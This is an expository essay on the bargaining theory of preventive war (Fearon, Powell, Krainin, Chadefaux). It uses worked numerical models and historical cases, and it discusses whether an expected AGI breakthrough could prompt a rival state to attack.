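# The bargaining theory of preventive war and its application to AGI

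## Preventive war and the puzzle of costly fighting

A preventive war is one that a state starts to prevent an expected loss of relative power, when its rival is not about to attack. The bargaining theory of war treats such a war as a failed negotiation. Two governments dispute something that either could fight for, but fighting would harm both, so the theory has to explain why they did not settle. Its explanation for preventive war is that a state growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its added power against its rival later. Political scientists developed this explanation through cases such as the two world wars. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether a government might attack a rival that seems close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI).

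### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War* (2011), sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later". A government that sees a rival growing stronger relative to it expects its bargaining position to weaken, the rival's demands to grow, and perhaps a war to come on worse terms. It therefore prefers to fight while it can still seriously damage the rival's capabilities. The main issue is power, and the specific dispute between the two states is secondary.

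A state starts a preemptive war to gain the advantage of striking first when it believes the enemy is about to attack. Like preventive war, preemption rests on the belief that fighting now is better than fighting later, but here "later" means days or weeks. According to Levy, preemptors do not want a war but feel they have no choice, while preventers want one soon to avoid the risk of a worse one in the long run.

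Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 is a fairly clear case of prevention. Russia was completing the trans-Siberian railway, enlarging its Far Eastern fleet and fortifying Port Arthur, which would leave Japan weaker in any later contest over Korea and Manchuria. No Russian attack was imminent. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, and the Israeli government thought an attack was near, though historians still argue about how near it was.

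Preventive action can range from a single air raid to a general war. Israeli aircraft destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007, and neither raid led to a war. German fear of a stronger Russia, by contrast, helped bring on the general war of 1914. The target of a limited strike may retaliate, so a government planning one has to consider the risk of war. Levy reserves the term "preventive war" for military force used to counter an adverse shift in military power. Covert action, rearmament and the search for allies may serve the same purpose, but he does not count them as preventive war.

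Levy is also uneasy about the label "preventive war" because most wars have several causes, and he knows of no case in which the preventive motive was enough by itself to cause a war. When he calls a war preventive, he means that this motive was the main cause.

### The bargaining range

A shift in power is not enough to explain a preventive war, as Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the article from which most of the later models descend. The rising state does not want to be attacked while it is still weak, so it has a strong reason to offer concessions, and we still need to explain why the declining state does not accept them. The older idea that war breaks out when both sides expect to gain more than they lose has the same gap, because both would still do better to reach the same result without the deaths and debts of fighting.

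In the one-period model, states A and B dispute something worth 1 in total, such as territory. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Each side also bears a cost of fighting, measured relative to the value of the stakes, so a war over something of little value counts as costly even if few people die.

Let p be 0.6 and let war cost each side 0.1. By fighting, A can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A will therefore refuse any peaceful share below 0.5, and B will refuse any deal that gives A more than 0.7, since that would leave B with less than 0.3. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better than war for both sides. These divisions make up the bargaining range. In general, the range runs from p − c<sub>A</sub> to p + c<sub>B</sub>, where c<sub>A</sub> and c<sub>B</sub> are the two sides' costs of war, so its width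 is the sum of those costs. The range therefore exists whenever war has any cost, and it widens as war becomes more destructive.

Slantchev's lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014) draw two consequences from this model. First, an unfair status quo does not produce war. Suppose A holds 0.8 of the territory and B holds 0.2, but B could expect 0.3 from fighting and so threatens war. A could expect only 0.5 from a war and would much rather give B a tenth of the territory, or somewhat more, so the border moves without fighting. Second, a state that is certain to lose a war may still keep some territory. If p = 1 and war would cost A 0.1, A can expect 0.9 from conquest, so B may be able to keep as much as 0.1 in negotiation. B loses this bargaining power only if conquest would cost A nothing.

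Powell, discussed below, instead treats the cost of war as the fraction d of the prize that fighting destroys. A's expected result is then p(1 − d) and B's is (1 − p)(1 − d). If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, A expects 0.48 and B expects 0.32, so the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68. The range is as wide as before but slightly lower, because the likelier winner now bears more of the loss.

Fearon's argument relies on three assumptions, which he considers undemanding. There must be a true probability of victory, even if the two sides disagree about what it is. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for everything to a guaranteed half, though he allows that Hitler may have. And what they are disputing must be divisible. Fearon also treats each state as a single actor, which leaves out leaders who gain from a war while others suffer its harms. He thinks this omitted mechanism is very important in practice, so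 the model is best read as a baseline for what remains to be explained when leaders are rational and do not push the harms of war onto others.

### Two ways to miss a bargain

If a better deal always exists, something must stop states from finding it or from trusting it. Fearon offers two main answers.

Private information is anything one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other does not. Suppose A still puts its chance of victory at 0.6, while B puts its own at 0.7. A insists on at least 0.5 and B on at least 0.6. These demands add up to more than 1, so no division can satisfy both. The two governments could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, so private information alone does not explain war. Each government also has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get better terms or hide it to keep the benefit of surprise, so the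 other side discounts whatever it hears.

In 1904, Russian leaders thought victory over Japan was almost certain, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds, and only if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but Fearon argues that it could not have used what it knew to bargain. The Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and a convincing demonstration would have revealed the plan of attack. The war can illustrate both prevention and private information, which helps explain why Levy hesitates over the label.

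A commitment problem can arise even when neither side has private information. Both sides know the odds of winning and can see a deal they prefer to war, but one of them will later have a reason to break it, and nobody can enforce it. Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can rely on a truce. In preventive war, the incentive to break the deal comes from a shift in power. The rising state would promise future moderation to avoid an attack now, but it will later be strong enough to demand more. Fearon concludes that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, whether or not it expects to be invaded.

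Better intelligence and franker diplomacy may solve an information problem, but not a commitment problem, in which one side will have reason to break its promise. In the standard information models, a government that knew everything about its rival would always prefer accommodating it to fighting. Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), finds this hard to reconcile with 1939, because the British government became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew surer of what he wanted. Powell does not deny that uncertainty shaped the 1930s, but he argues that it cannot fully explain a war that drew closer as the uncertainty diminished.

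Fearon also allowed for a third explanation, that some things cannot be divided. Two princes cannot each have half of the Spanish throne, for example. He doubted that this often matters, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another or take turns. Powell goes further and shows that indivisibility does not explain war even where it is real. If the territory in the example above must go whole to one side, war still gives A an expected 0.5 and B an expected 0.3. Drawing lots, with a 0.6 chance for A, gives them an expected 0.6 and 0.4, because nothing is destroyed. Both sides therefore prefer the draw to war, but they have no way to make the loser accept the result when it could still go to war. This is a commitment problem, so Powell counts "two, not three" rationalist approaches. He also describes another mechanism, in which arming forever to deter an attack costs more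 than a single war to remove the threat, but the preventive argument does not depend on it.

### Patience and power shifts

Preventive war makes sense only to a government that looks ahead, so models of it have more than one period. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a state puts on the next period compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, a benefit of 1 next year counts as 0.9 today, and the same benefit a year later counts as 0.81. A benefit of 1 every year forever, starting this year, is worth 1/(1 − δ), which here is 10. If δ is 0.5, it is worth only 2, half of it from the current year. A patient government, with δ close to 1, has far more to lose from a bad future, and in these models that can make it readier to fight now.

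"Power" also has a narrower meaning in the models than in ordinary speech. A power shift is a change in what each side could secure by fighting, which Powell describes as the payoff a state can "lock in". Suppose the winner of a war keeps the whole yearly stream from then on, less the fifth that the war destroys. With p = 0.6 and δ = 0.9, A can lock in 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8, and B can lock in 3.2. If p rises to 0.8, A's payoff rises to 6.4 and B's falls to 1.6. B has lost half of what it could have secured by fighting, even though there has been no war and its economy may have grown. A is the rising state and B the declining one only relative to each other. A new weapon or a richer treasury is not a power shift if it leaves the expected result of a war unchanged.

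This notion of power is abstract, and Levy objects that leaders worry about specific developments, such as a railway, an army reform or a reactor. He also distinguishes gradual change, such as uneven growth in population or industry, from step-level increases, in which a state crosses a threshold through an arms purchase or a technological breakthrough. His clearest example is the nuclear threshold. People who fear a war over AGI have this kind of step-level increase in mind.

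### AGI and the expectation of it

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, unlike systems built for one job, such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Definitions differ over which people set the standard. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult, while Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI, and they think it might follow soon after.

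In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man offered a definition or a test. For the question of war, whether a system is called AGI matters less than whether it would give one state an advantage that the other lacks. A system that both rivals can use to the same effect does not shift power between them.

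The expectation of such an advantage could produce a preventive war. Levy's earlier *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987) traces the motive to leaders' perceptions of decline and their fear of what will follow. If AGI would give its first owner the advantage its believers expect, an attack after the breakthrough would come too late. A government determined to stop it would therefore have to decide whether to attack before it could observe or measure the technology. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) describes an all-out race to AGI as the product of the same expectation, that the first state to reach it will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead.

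The expectation can lead to war even if it is wrong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it unclear whether AI could ever give one state that kind of dominance, but they warn that adversaries who believe it could may take extreme preventive action. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will make the opposite mistake and dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them slower to fight over it.

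The danger does not necessarily end once one state has AGI. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) judge the probability of preventive war to be low in absolute terms, but find an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI more likely than an attack to prevent one. An attack to preserve a monopoly would come from the state that got AGI first, which expects to decline relative to others as they catch up.

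Fear of a rival's AGI could therefore supply a preventive motive, but on Levy's reading of history, a motive alone has never been enough to cause war. The bargaining models are more demanding. Both sides know that war is wasteful, so one of them must still prefer it to every promise the other can credibly make. Does a rival's expected AGI breakthrough meet the conditions under which these models predict war?

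## Why a rising state cannot promise restraint

Fearon built a model to find out when a rising state's promise of restraint is not credible enough to keep the peace. In the model, governments repeat the one-period bargain every year, so each must weigh what it can get now against what it will get in all later years.

### The model

A rising state, A, and a declining state, B, dispute something that yields 1 a year, such as the income from a territory. Each year A demands a share of it, and B either accepts the rest or goes to war. A wins a war with probability p. The winner takes the whole yield from then on, and each side bears a one-time cost, which is c for B. Power shifts only once, when p rises from p<sub>1</sub> in the first year to p<sub>2</sub> in the second, where it stays. Both governments know all of this from the start.

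Let δ be 0.9, so that the whole yield forever is worth 10. Let p rise from 0.4 to 0.7, and let each side lose 2 by fighting, as much as two years of the whole yield. If they fight in the first year, A can expect 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2, and B can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. War would destroy 4 of the 10, so many peaceful divisions would be better for both. For example, if A took 40 percent every year and B took 60 percent, they would have 4 and 6. But this division requires A to keep accepting 40 percent in the second year, after p has risen.

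### What the rising state will demand

The way to answer this is to begin after the shift and work backward, counting only the promises and threats that a government would want to carry out when the time came. By fighting in the second year, B could expect 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. A peaceful share of 0.1 a year is also worth 1, so A can demand 0.9 and B will put up with it. If A asked for more, B would fight, and A has no reason to ask for less. In general, A's demand in every year after the shift is

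p<sub>2</sub> + c(1 − δ).

The first part is A's chance of winning. The second part is B's loss from fighting, converted to a yearly amount. A single loss of 2 is equivalent to losing 0.2 a year forever. A can add this amount to its demand because B would give up that much to avoid fighting. The 40/60 split therefore lasts one year, and in the second year A raises its share to 0.9.

In the first year, the most A can offer B is the whole yield. B would then get 1 at once and 0.1 in each later year. The later amounts are together worth 0.9 today, so the total is 1.9, less than the 4 that B can get by fighting.

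| Outcome | Rising state (A) | Declining state (B) |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year | 2 | 4 |
| The best peace A can credibly offer | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| A lasting 40/60 split | 4 | 6 |

A would gladly give up more to avoid war. If it gave B the whole of the first year's yield and a third of the yield in every later year, B would have 4, as much as it expects from war, and A would have 6 instead of 2. But once the second year came, B would accept a tenth, and nothing would oblige A to give the third it had promised.

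### The condition for war

The same comparison works for any numbers. B fights in the first year if

(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ(1 − x<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − δ),

where x<sub>2</sub> is A's later demand. The left side is what B expects from war now, and the right side is the best credible peace. Putting in the value of x<sub>2</sub> and multiplying through by 1 − δ reduces this to Fearon's condition:

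δp<sub>2</sub> − p<sub>1</sub> > c(1 − δ)².

In the example, the left side is 0.63 − 0.4 = 0.23 and the right side is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so B attacks.

A smaller shift leaves room for a deal. If p rose only to 0.45, A would later demand 0.65. B's remaining 0.35 a year would be worth 3.15 today, so B would also need 0.85 of the first year's yield to match the 4 it expects from war. A can give B that much and keep 0.15. The more p<sub>2</sub> rises, the less A can keep, and at about 0.47 it must give B the entire first year's yield. A rise of only about seven percentage points is therefore enough to cause war. The threshold is this low because B's loss is permanent and A has only one year's yield to make up for it. Powell later found a general condition for how large and fast a shift must be to cause war, and Fearon wrote about AGI in a 2025 essay.

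The condition holds only while A's later demand is no more than the whole yield, which in this example means that war costs B 3 or less. If war cost B more than that, B would give up everything after the shift, so the best peace would be worth only 1, the first year's yield. Fighting now would be worth 6 minus the cost. B would therefore keep the peace once the cost to B reached 5, half the value of everything in dispute. Applying the formula without this limit would overstate the likelihood of war between states that could ruin each other.

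In this model, patience makes war more likely, because the condition is easier to meet when δ is high. In many other games, a long future helps people cooperate, because each can punish the other later for cheating. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011) tested the model's prediction with pairs of students who played Fearon's game for money. The player in A's position had a 0.3 chance of winning in the first round and 0.7 afterward, and rejecting an offer cost each player 0.2. After each round, a computer randomly decided whether the pair would continue, with a 0.7 chance of another round in one group and 0.3 in the other. The model predicts war only in the group with the longer expected future.

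Once the students had some practice, they rejected 63 percent of first-round offers in the group with the longer future and 51 percent in the other. The gap was wider for generous offers of at least 0.7, at 61 against 35 percent. Beginners' overall rejection rates did not differ between the groups. The direction of the difference among practiced players fits the model, but the rates themselves do not, since the model predicts that B will reject every offer in the group with the longer future and none in the other. Many players refused deals that they should have taken, so something besides the commitment problem also influenced their choices.

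### Fear of the later peace

In the example, no war would follow the shift if B let it happen, because A would get 9 from peace and only 5 from fighting. B fights in the first year because it fears the terms of that peace.

In this model, B does better by fighting even though A, the rising state, would never attack. Pointing out that A would never attack, as people often do, therefore does not answer the argument for preventive war. To change B's mind, A would have to show that it would not use its new strength to demand more. A state can make such demands without firing a shot, and perhaps without an explicit threat, because both sides know how a war would probably end.

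Fearon illustrates this with the 1991 Gulf War. In his view, the American government fought to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it could dictate terms to countries that relied on it. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia. He adds that the danger was clear without knowing Saddam Hussein's intentions, because fewer competing sellers of oil would have meant higher prices under almost any ruler.

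The distrust in the model likewise comes from the situation. B understands A's motives perfectly and knows that A dislikes war, but it also knows that A will be able to get 90 percent without one. Even if A sincerely decides in the first year to demand less, it will still be able to get that much in the second year.

The argument holds only if A wants more than it has. If B knew that A would be content with 60 percent after the shift, B could expect up to 4.6 from peace and would not attack. But A could not convince B with assurances alone, because an ambitious A would give the same ones. Fearon accepts that such doubts about intentions matter a great deal in practice, even though the commitment problem does not depend on them.

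In Fearon's model, both governments put p at 0.4 now and 0.7 next year, and this agreement helps to cause the war. If B wrongly believed that p would stay at 0.4, it would expect tolerable terms in later years and would accept a deal now. Better forecasts of a rival's growth can therefore make a preventive war more likely. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, by contrast, argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative power.

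### The threat the declining state cannot make

B also has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself in the first year to fight any later demand above 60 percent. If it could, then after the shift A would accept a peaceful 60 percent, worth 6, rather than fight a war worth 5. B would keep 40 percent a year, worth 4, which is as much as it could expect from fighting in the first year, so it would have no need to attack.

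A would not believe B's threat. If A demanded 80 percent in the second year, B could accept and have 2, or fight and have 1. B would accept, whatever it had said before. The usual remedy in repeated games, punishing a partner who breaks a deal, fails for the same reason. B would have to punish A when B was weak, and would hurt itself by doing so.

War thus breaks out in the first year because A cannot credibly promise to ask for little, and B cannot credibly promise to fight if A asks for a lot. Either promise would keep the peace if the other side believed it.

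### Giving up new strength

A could also make itself weaker. In the example, it expects only 2 from the war its growth provokes. If it could hold its chance of victory at 0.45, B would accept a deal and A would get 6. Fearon therefore argues that a rising state can have reason to limit its new strength or hand some of it over, if it can do so reliably. This works where a promise fails because it limits what A can take later.

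Fearon only sketched this idea. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) develops it in a two-period model in which two states divide both a territory and the resources, such as weapons, that decide who would win a war. In the model, states that can bargain freely over both never fight, however large or fast the expected shift in power. A shift in power is therefore not enough to explain a war, and one also has to explain what stopped the states from trading the power itself.

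Eighteenth-century European diplomats expected a state that gained territory to let its rivals gain something too, so that they would have less reason to attack it. They called this compensation. The first partition of Poland, in 1772, is an example. Russia had been winning a war against the Ottoman Empire since 1768, and by the end of 1769 it had taken Moldavia and Wallachia, on Austria's eastern border. According to Chadefaux, Austrian leaders were less worried about the territory itself than about how it would strengthen Russia in the long run.

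Frederick II of Prussia wanted to stay out of a war between Austria and Russia. According to EBSCO's *Partitioning of Poland*, he suggested that Russia take Polish land instead of the two principalities, and that Austria and Prussia take matching shares. The three governments signed a treaty in August 1772. Poland lost about a third of its people and almost a third of its land, by the figures in German History in Documents and Images. The bargain kept the peace among the three great powers by taking land from a fourth state that was too weak to refuse.

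Opportunity was a motive alongside fear of a shift in power. In his memoirs (reproduced by Fordham University), Frederick describes the Russian war as an opportunity that only a dull or inept ruler would have missed. Sofka (2001), in *The eighteenth century international system*, argues more generally that the great powers of the time wanted primacy and that any balance among them was mostly unintended. Greedy rulers can still strike this kind of bargain, because the model requires only that each prefer its share to a war.

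Chadefaux's more recent example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The American government had planned a navy "second to none", and Britain could see that it would soon fall behind. The treaty led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. It is less clear that it prevented a war, since few people now think Britain would have attacked the United States. Chadefaux replies that such successes are hard to see because states often restrain their growth quietly, before a crisis begins.

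He also gives several reasons why a trade in power may fail. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbor becomes weaker against all the others. Morale, experience and knowledge are hard to transfer. Economic growth is a source of military power, but people also want it for its own sake, so China, for instance, might refuse to slow its economy just to reassure its neighbors. Leaders may also face a backlash at home. In 1930 a would-be assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi, who had agreed to a naval treaty that many in the army and on the right saw as treason.

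Some kinds of power, such as a state's first nuclear weapon, come only in large pieces. A small concession from a rising state may then fail to satisfy its rival, while a large one makes the rival the stronger side and the one that cannot promise restraint. Fearon sees a similar difficulty in the Soviet attack on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to protect Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, partly because it thought he would use the islands to press for more. Fearon suggests that Stalin's inability to make a believable promise may have helped cause a war that both sides wanted to avoid.

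### What the model assumes

Like the one-period model, this one treats each state as a single actor with fixed aims, so the same government makes a promise and later breaks it. In practice, a leader who would have kept the promise may lose office to one who will not. Chadefaux regards this as a second commitment problem, besides the one caused by the shift in power.

Fearon also lets A make every demand, so A captures everything the two sides save by not fighting. The example does not depend on this assumption. Suppose that after the shift the two sides split the savings equally, which would give A 70 percent and B 30 percent. Even if B also received all of the first year's yield, peace would be worth only 3.7 to B, less than the 4 it expects from war.

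In this model, neither government decides whether p will rise, and neither can hide the change. Powell suggests uneven economic growth or social and political development as possible causes. A state that builds a new weapon chooses to shift power, perhaps in secret, so that case needs a different model.

The example's most important assumption may be that the winner takes everything permanently. B's payoff of 4 from fighting includes a 60 percent chance of never facing A's demands again. Suppose the winner instead received the whole yield for a limited number of years, after which A returned to 0.7 and bargaining resumed. With the other numbers unchanged, B would attack only if that period lasted at least seven years. A shorter period would not make up for B's losses from the war, so B would do better to accept A's offer in the first year and give way afterward.

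## How large and how fast the shift must be

How large a shift must be to cause war in Fearon's example depends partly on who keeps what the two sides save by not fighting. If A, the rising state, keeps all of it, war follows when p will rise from 0.4 to more than about 0.47. If the two sides split the savings equally after the shift, p has to rise above 0.67, and if B keeps them all, above 0.87. Powell looked for a condition that would lead to war however the two sides shared the savings, so he compared war with the best peace B could get.

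### Powell's condition

Powell uses the same setting as Fearon's model but states the condition in terms of what each side can lock in by fighting. Let V be the value of the whole stream of benefits, which total 1 a year. L<sub>A</sub> and L<sub>B</sub> are what A and B can lock in by fighting this year, and L<sub>A</sub>′ is what A can lock in by fighting next year.

To keep the peace, A can give B the whole of this year's yield, which is 1. From next year on, A can credibly promise B no more than V − L<sub>A</sub>′, because A could get L<sub>A</sub>′ by fighting and would never settle for less. B therefore fights if

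L<sub>B</sub> > 1 + δ(V − L<sub>A</sub>′).

The whole stream consists of this year's yield and the discounted value of the rest, so V = 1 + δV. The condition then becomes

L<sub>B</sub> + δL<sub>A</sub>′ > V.

In other words, what B could get by fighting now and what A could get by fighting next year add up to more than there is to divide. Subtracting L<sub>A</sub> from both sides gives Powell's own version:

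δL<sub>A</sub>′ − L<sub>A</sub> > V − (L<sub>A</sub> + L<sub>B</sub>).

The left side is the one-year rise in what A can lock in. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared under peace after subtracting the two lock-in payoffs. War follows when the rise is larger than the surplus.

Suppose δ is 0.96, so the whole stream is worth 25, and war destroys a fifth of it, leaving 20. With p at 0.4, A can lock in 8 and B can lock in 12, so the surplus is 5. If p will be 0.7 next year, A will be able to lock in 14, which is worth 13.44 today. That rise of 5.44 exceeds the surplus, so B attacks. If p will be only 0.65, the rise is 4.48, which is less than the surplus, and a deal is possible.

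For very patient states, with δ close to 1, the condition reduces to

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in p. The left side is what B loses by fighting later instead of now, and the right side is what war destroys. Dividing by 1 − d shows that p must rise by more than d/(1 − d) in a single period. If war destroys 20 percent of the value, p must jump by more than 0.25.

| Share of value that war destroys (d) | Rise in p needed for war |
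|---|---|
| 5 percent | more than 0.05 |
| 10 percent | more than 0.11 |
| 20 percent | more than 0.25 |
| 30 percent | more than 0.43 |
| 40 percent | more than 0.67 |
| 50 percent | more than 1, which is impossible |

The smallest shift in power that meets the condition for preventive war rises faster than the share of what is in dispute that war would destroy. If war would destroy half or more, even a change from certain defeat to certain victory would be too small. This matters a great deal for states with nuclear weapons.

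Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a more general version in which chance can affect the shift. The condition then depends on the expected rise in p. If a rival has an even chance of a breakthrough that would raise p by 0.4, the expected rise is 0.2, which is less than the 0.25 required. The same breakthrough would be more than enough if it were certain. If the two sides' situation never changes, the condition cannot hold, because neither side's lock-in payoff grows.

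The same article finds this mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and party politics. In Fearon's model of civil war, rebels fight while the government is briefly weak. The government would gladly make concessions to avoid a fight, but it will probably recover soon and then take them back.

Speed matters because A can hand over only one year's yield in a year. If power shifts slowly, A has many years in which to pay B for keeping the peace. Anything that lets A pay more at once, such as borrowing or foreign aid, has a similar effect, as Powell points out in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*. A bad year makes war more likely, because A then has less to give and may be unable to compensate B for even a modest shift.

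### First-strike advantages

The condition also covers preemption. Suppose A wins with probability p + f if it strikes first and p − f if B does, so that 2f measures the advantage of striking first. For patient states, bargaining is sure to break down when

2f(1 − d) > d.

This is the formula for preventive war with 2f in place of Δ.

Suppose each side has an even chance of winning a war (p = 0.5), war destroys a fifth of the value at stake (d = 0.2), and striking first raises a side's chance of winning by f. If f is 0.1, each side can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the value from striking first, so an even split satisfies both. If f is 0.15, each can expect 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52, and no division gives both that much. Drawing lots would still be better for both than war, as it is when the prize can't be divided, but neither could trust the other to go through with it instead of attacking.

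In Powell's account, a state that keeps negotiating gives up its chance to strike first and leaves that chance to its rival. This shifts power toward the rival even if no factory or army grows, and it can happen in days. Levy's distinction between preemption and prevention remains useful for describing what leaders fear, but in Powell's model both kinds of war result from the same calculation.

### Strategic territory

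A concession can also shift power if it gives the other side a source of military strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the 1938 Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the 1967 war. B may seem better off fighting than making even a small concession of this kind, because each one would leave it less able to resist the next demand.

In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) showed that this reasoning is incomplete. In his model, state A proposes a division of territory each year, and state B accepts it or goes to war. A's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held the year before, so any land B gives up makes A stronger the following year. The two states never fight as long as A's chance of winning rises smoothly with its territory, because A can always ask for so little that B prefers another year of peace with what it has left.

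For example, suppose A's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each side starts with half. As in Fearon's earlier example, δ is 0.9 and war costs B 2. A then takes 2 percent of the territory every year without a war, and B has nothing left after 25 years. If territory had no effect on power, A would take 20 percent in the first year and then stop. B resists much harder when land brings strength, so A needs ten years to gain the same 20 percent, but A then keeps taking more until B is gone.

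This outcome depends on letting A make all the offers. Fearon also found patterns that hold under a much wider range of bargaining rules. If a little extra land greatly changes the odds of winning a war when the two sides are nearly equal, a state that starts with a clear advantage tends to absorb the other. If the extra land changes those odds only slightly, concessions tend to lead to a roughly equal division. In both cases he assumes that land changes hands peacefully and always in the same direction.

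War becomes possible when A's chance of winning jumps as its territory reaches a certain point. A mountain pass, a ridge or the far bank of a river may have far more military value than the land on either side of it. B then cannot offer a slice that is large enough to satisfy A but too small to affect the military balance. A would like to promise not to exploit its new position, but once its troops are there, it will have every reason to break that promise. B may therefore refuse to give up a small piece of land even though it would have given up much more elsewhere.

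The jump leads to war only if one side is already dissatisfied, meaning it would rather fight than live with the present border. Otherwise the border stays where it is. Land that can change hands only in whole pieces can cause the same problem as a mountain pass. Fearon also reports the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner's suggestion that the jump may be in people's minds. Leaders may believe that they have a chance with what they hold now but would surely be defeated if they gave up any more.

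How large the jump must be to cause war depends on which state makes the offers. If the dissatisfied state makes them all, a jump of any size can cause war between sufficiently patient states, because the other state gets none of the savings from peace to offset its loss of power. If the other state makes the offers, Powell shows that the jump must exceed d/(1 − d), the same threshold as in preventive war. A minor river would probably not produce a jump that large if war were at all destructive.

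### Whether real shifts are fast enough

Powell's condition requires a very fast shift unless war would destroy little of the value in dispute. If p rose by 7 percentage points in a single year, for example, patient states would meet the condition only if war destroyed less than about 6.5 percent of that value.

Powell thought that uneven economic growth shifts power too slowly to cause war through this mechanism, though he added that it is extremely hard to find plausible values for such simple models. In his later chapter, he conceded that a shift larger than the whole bargaining surplus "may seem substantively suspect". One reason is that if A grows richer, B can offset part of the change by spending more of its own income on arms.

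Power can shift faster than it does through economic growth. An ally that changes sides can immediately transform the balance between two rivals, which models with only two actors leave out. Powell cites a study by Fearon and David Laitin of 30 civil wars, chosen at random from the 139 that had begun since 1945. They found that changes in foreign support for one side were associated with the end of the fighting, and that most of these changes did not seem to result from events in the war itself. This is some evidence that causes outside a war can shift power suddenly, though it concerns how wars end more than how they begin.

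### Slow and persistent shifts

Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, argues that a slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough. Powell's condition compares this year with the next, but A can wait until the shift is complete before using its new strength, and B knows this.

Suppose the shift takes k years, after which A's chance of winning is p<sub>k</sub>. If peace lasts that long, A can then lock in a payoff based on p<sub>k</sub>, and this prospect already has a value today, discounted by δ once for each year of waiting. When that value and what B can lock in now add up to more than the whole stream, peace cannot last all k years. With war destroying a fraction d, this happens when

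δ<sup>k</sup>p<sub>k</sub> > p + d/(1 − d).

When k = 1, this is Powell's condition again. If p starts at 1/3, δ = 0.96 and d = 0.2, the minimum yearly growth in p needed for war is as follows.

| Length of the shift | Growth in p needed each year | p at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 82 percent | 0.61 |
| 2 years | 38 percent | 0.63 |
| 12 years | about 9 percent | 0.95 |

These rates are percentages of p, A's chance of victory, so growth of 82 percent takes p from 0.33 to 0.61. When the shift takes longer, a much lower yearly rate is enough to cause war, but the total rise in p must be larger. Over one year p must rise by about 27 percentage points. Over twelve years it must rise by about 62, from one in three to about 95 percent.

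On the slow path, the total shift must be larger to cause war because A has more time to make concessions. B could secure 13.3 by fighting at once. Receiving the whole yield from A for twelve years would be worth 9.7 to B today, so B would need only about 3.7 more, in today's value, from all later years. A can credibly promise that much unless by then it will be almost sure to win a war.

This also limits how slow the shift can be. With these numbers, a shift that takes 14 years or more cannot meet the condition, because even certain victory at the end would be too distant to matter enough. The slowest steady growth that meets the condition is a little under 9 percent a year for 13 years. Persistence therefore lowers the required rate a great deal, but p still has to grow quickly for more than a decade.

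Greater patience lowers the required rate further. If δ is 0.99 instead of 0.96, growth of about 3 percent a year for 30 years is enough, and p ends near 0.79. If δ is almost 1, the speed of the rise doesn't matter, but the total rise must still exceed d/(1 − d), which is again 0.25 in this example.

Krainin uses this result to connect the bargaining models with power transition theory, an older theory that explains major wars by the long rise of a challenger to the leading state. But in his model, both governments know the whole future path of power from the start. A real government would have to be confident that its rival would keep growing for decades, and be willing to fight now because of it. A slow shift also gives the two states more time to bargain over the sources of power, and in Chadefaux's model such bargaining can prevent war.

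### Delayed war

Krainin's other main finding is that a shift can cause war only after some delay. Each year, B must choose between fighting now and accepting A's offer while keeping the option of fighting next year. If B's chances of winning will hardly change by next year, B loses little by waiting, and A can compensate it for that loss.

Let δ be 0.96 and d be 0.2 again, and suppose both states know that p will be 0.30, 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33 in the first four years and will then jump to 0.70 for good. In each of the first three years, A can keep the peace by giving B about three-quarters of the yield. In the fourth year, fighting is worth 13.4 to B. The most A can credibly offer for peace is all of that year's yield plus what remains for B after the jump, which is worth about 11.6 in total, so B attacks just before the jump.

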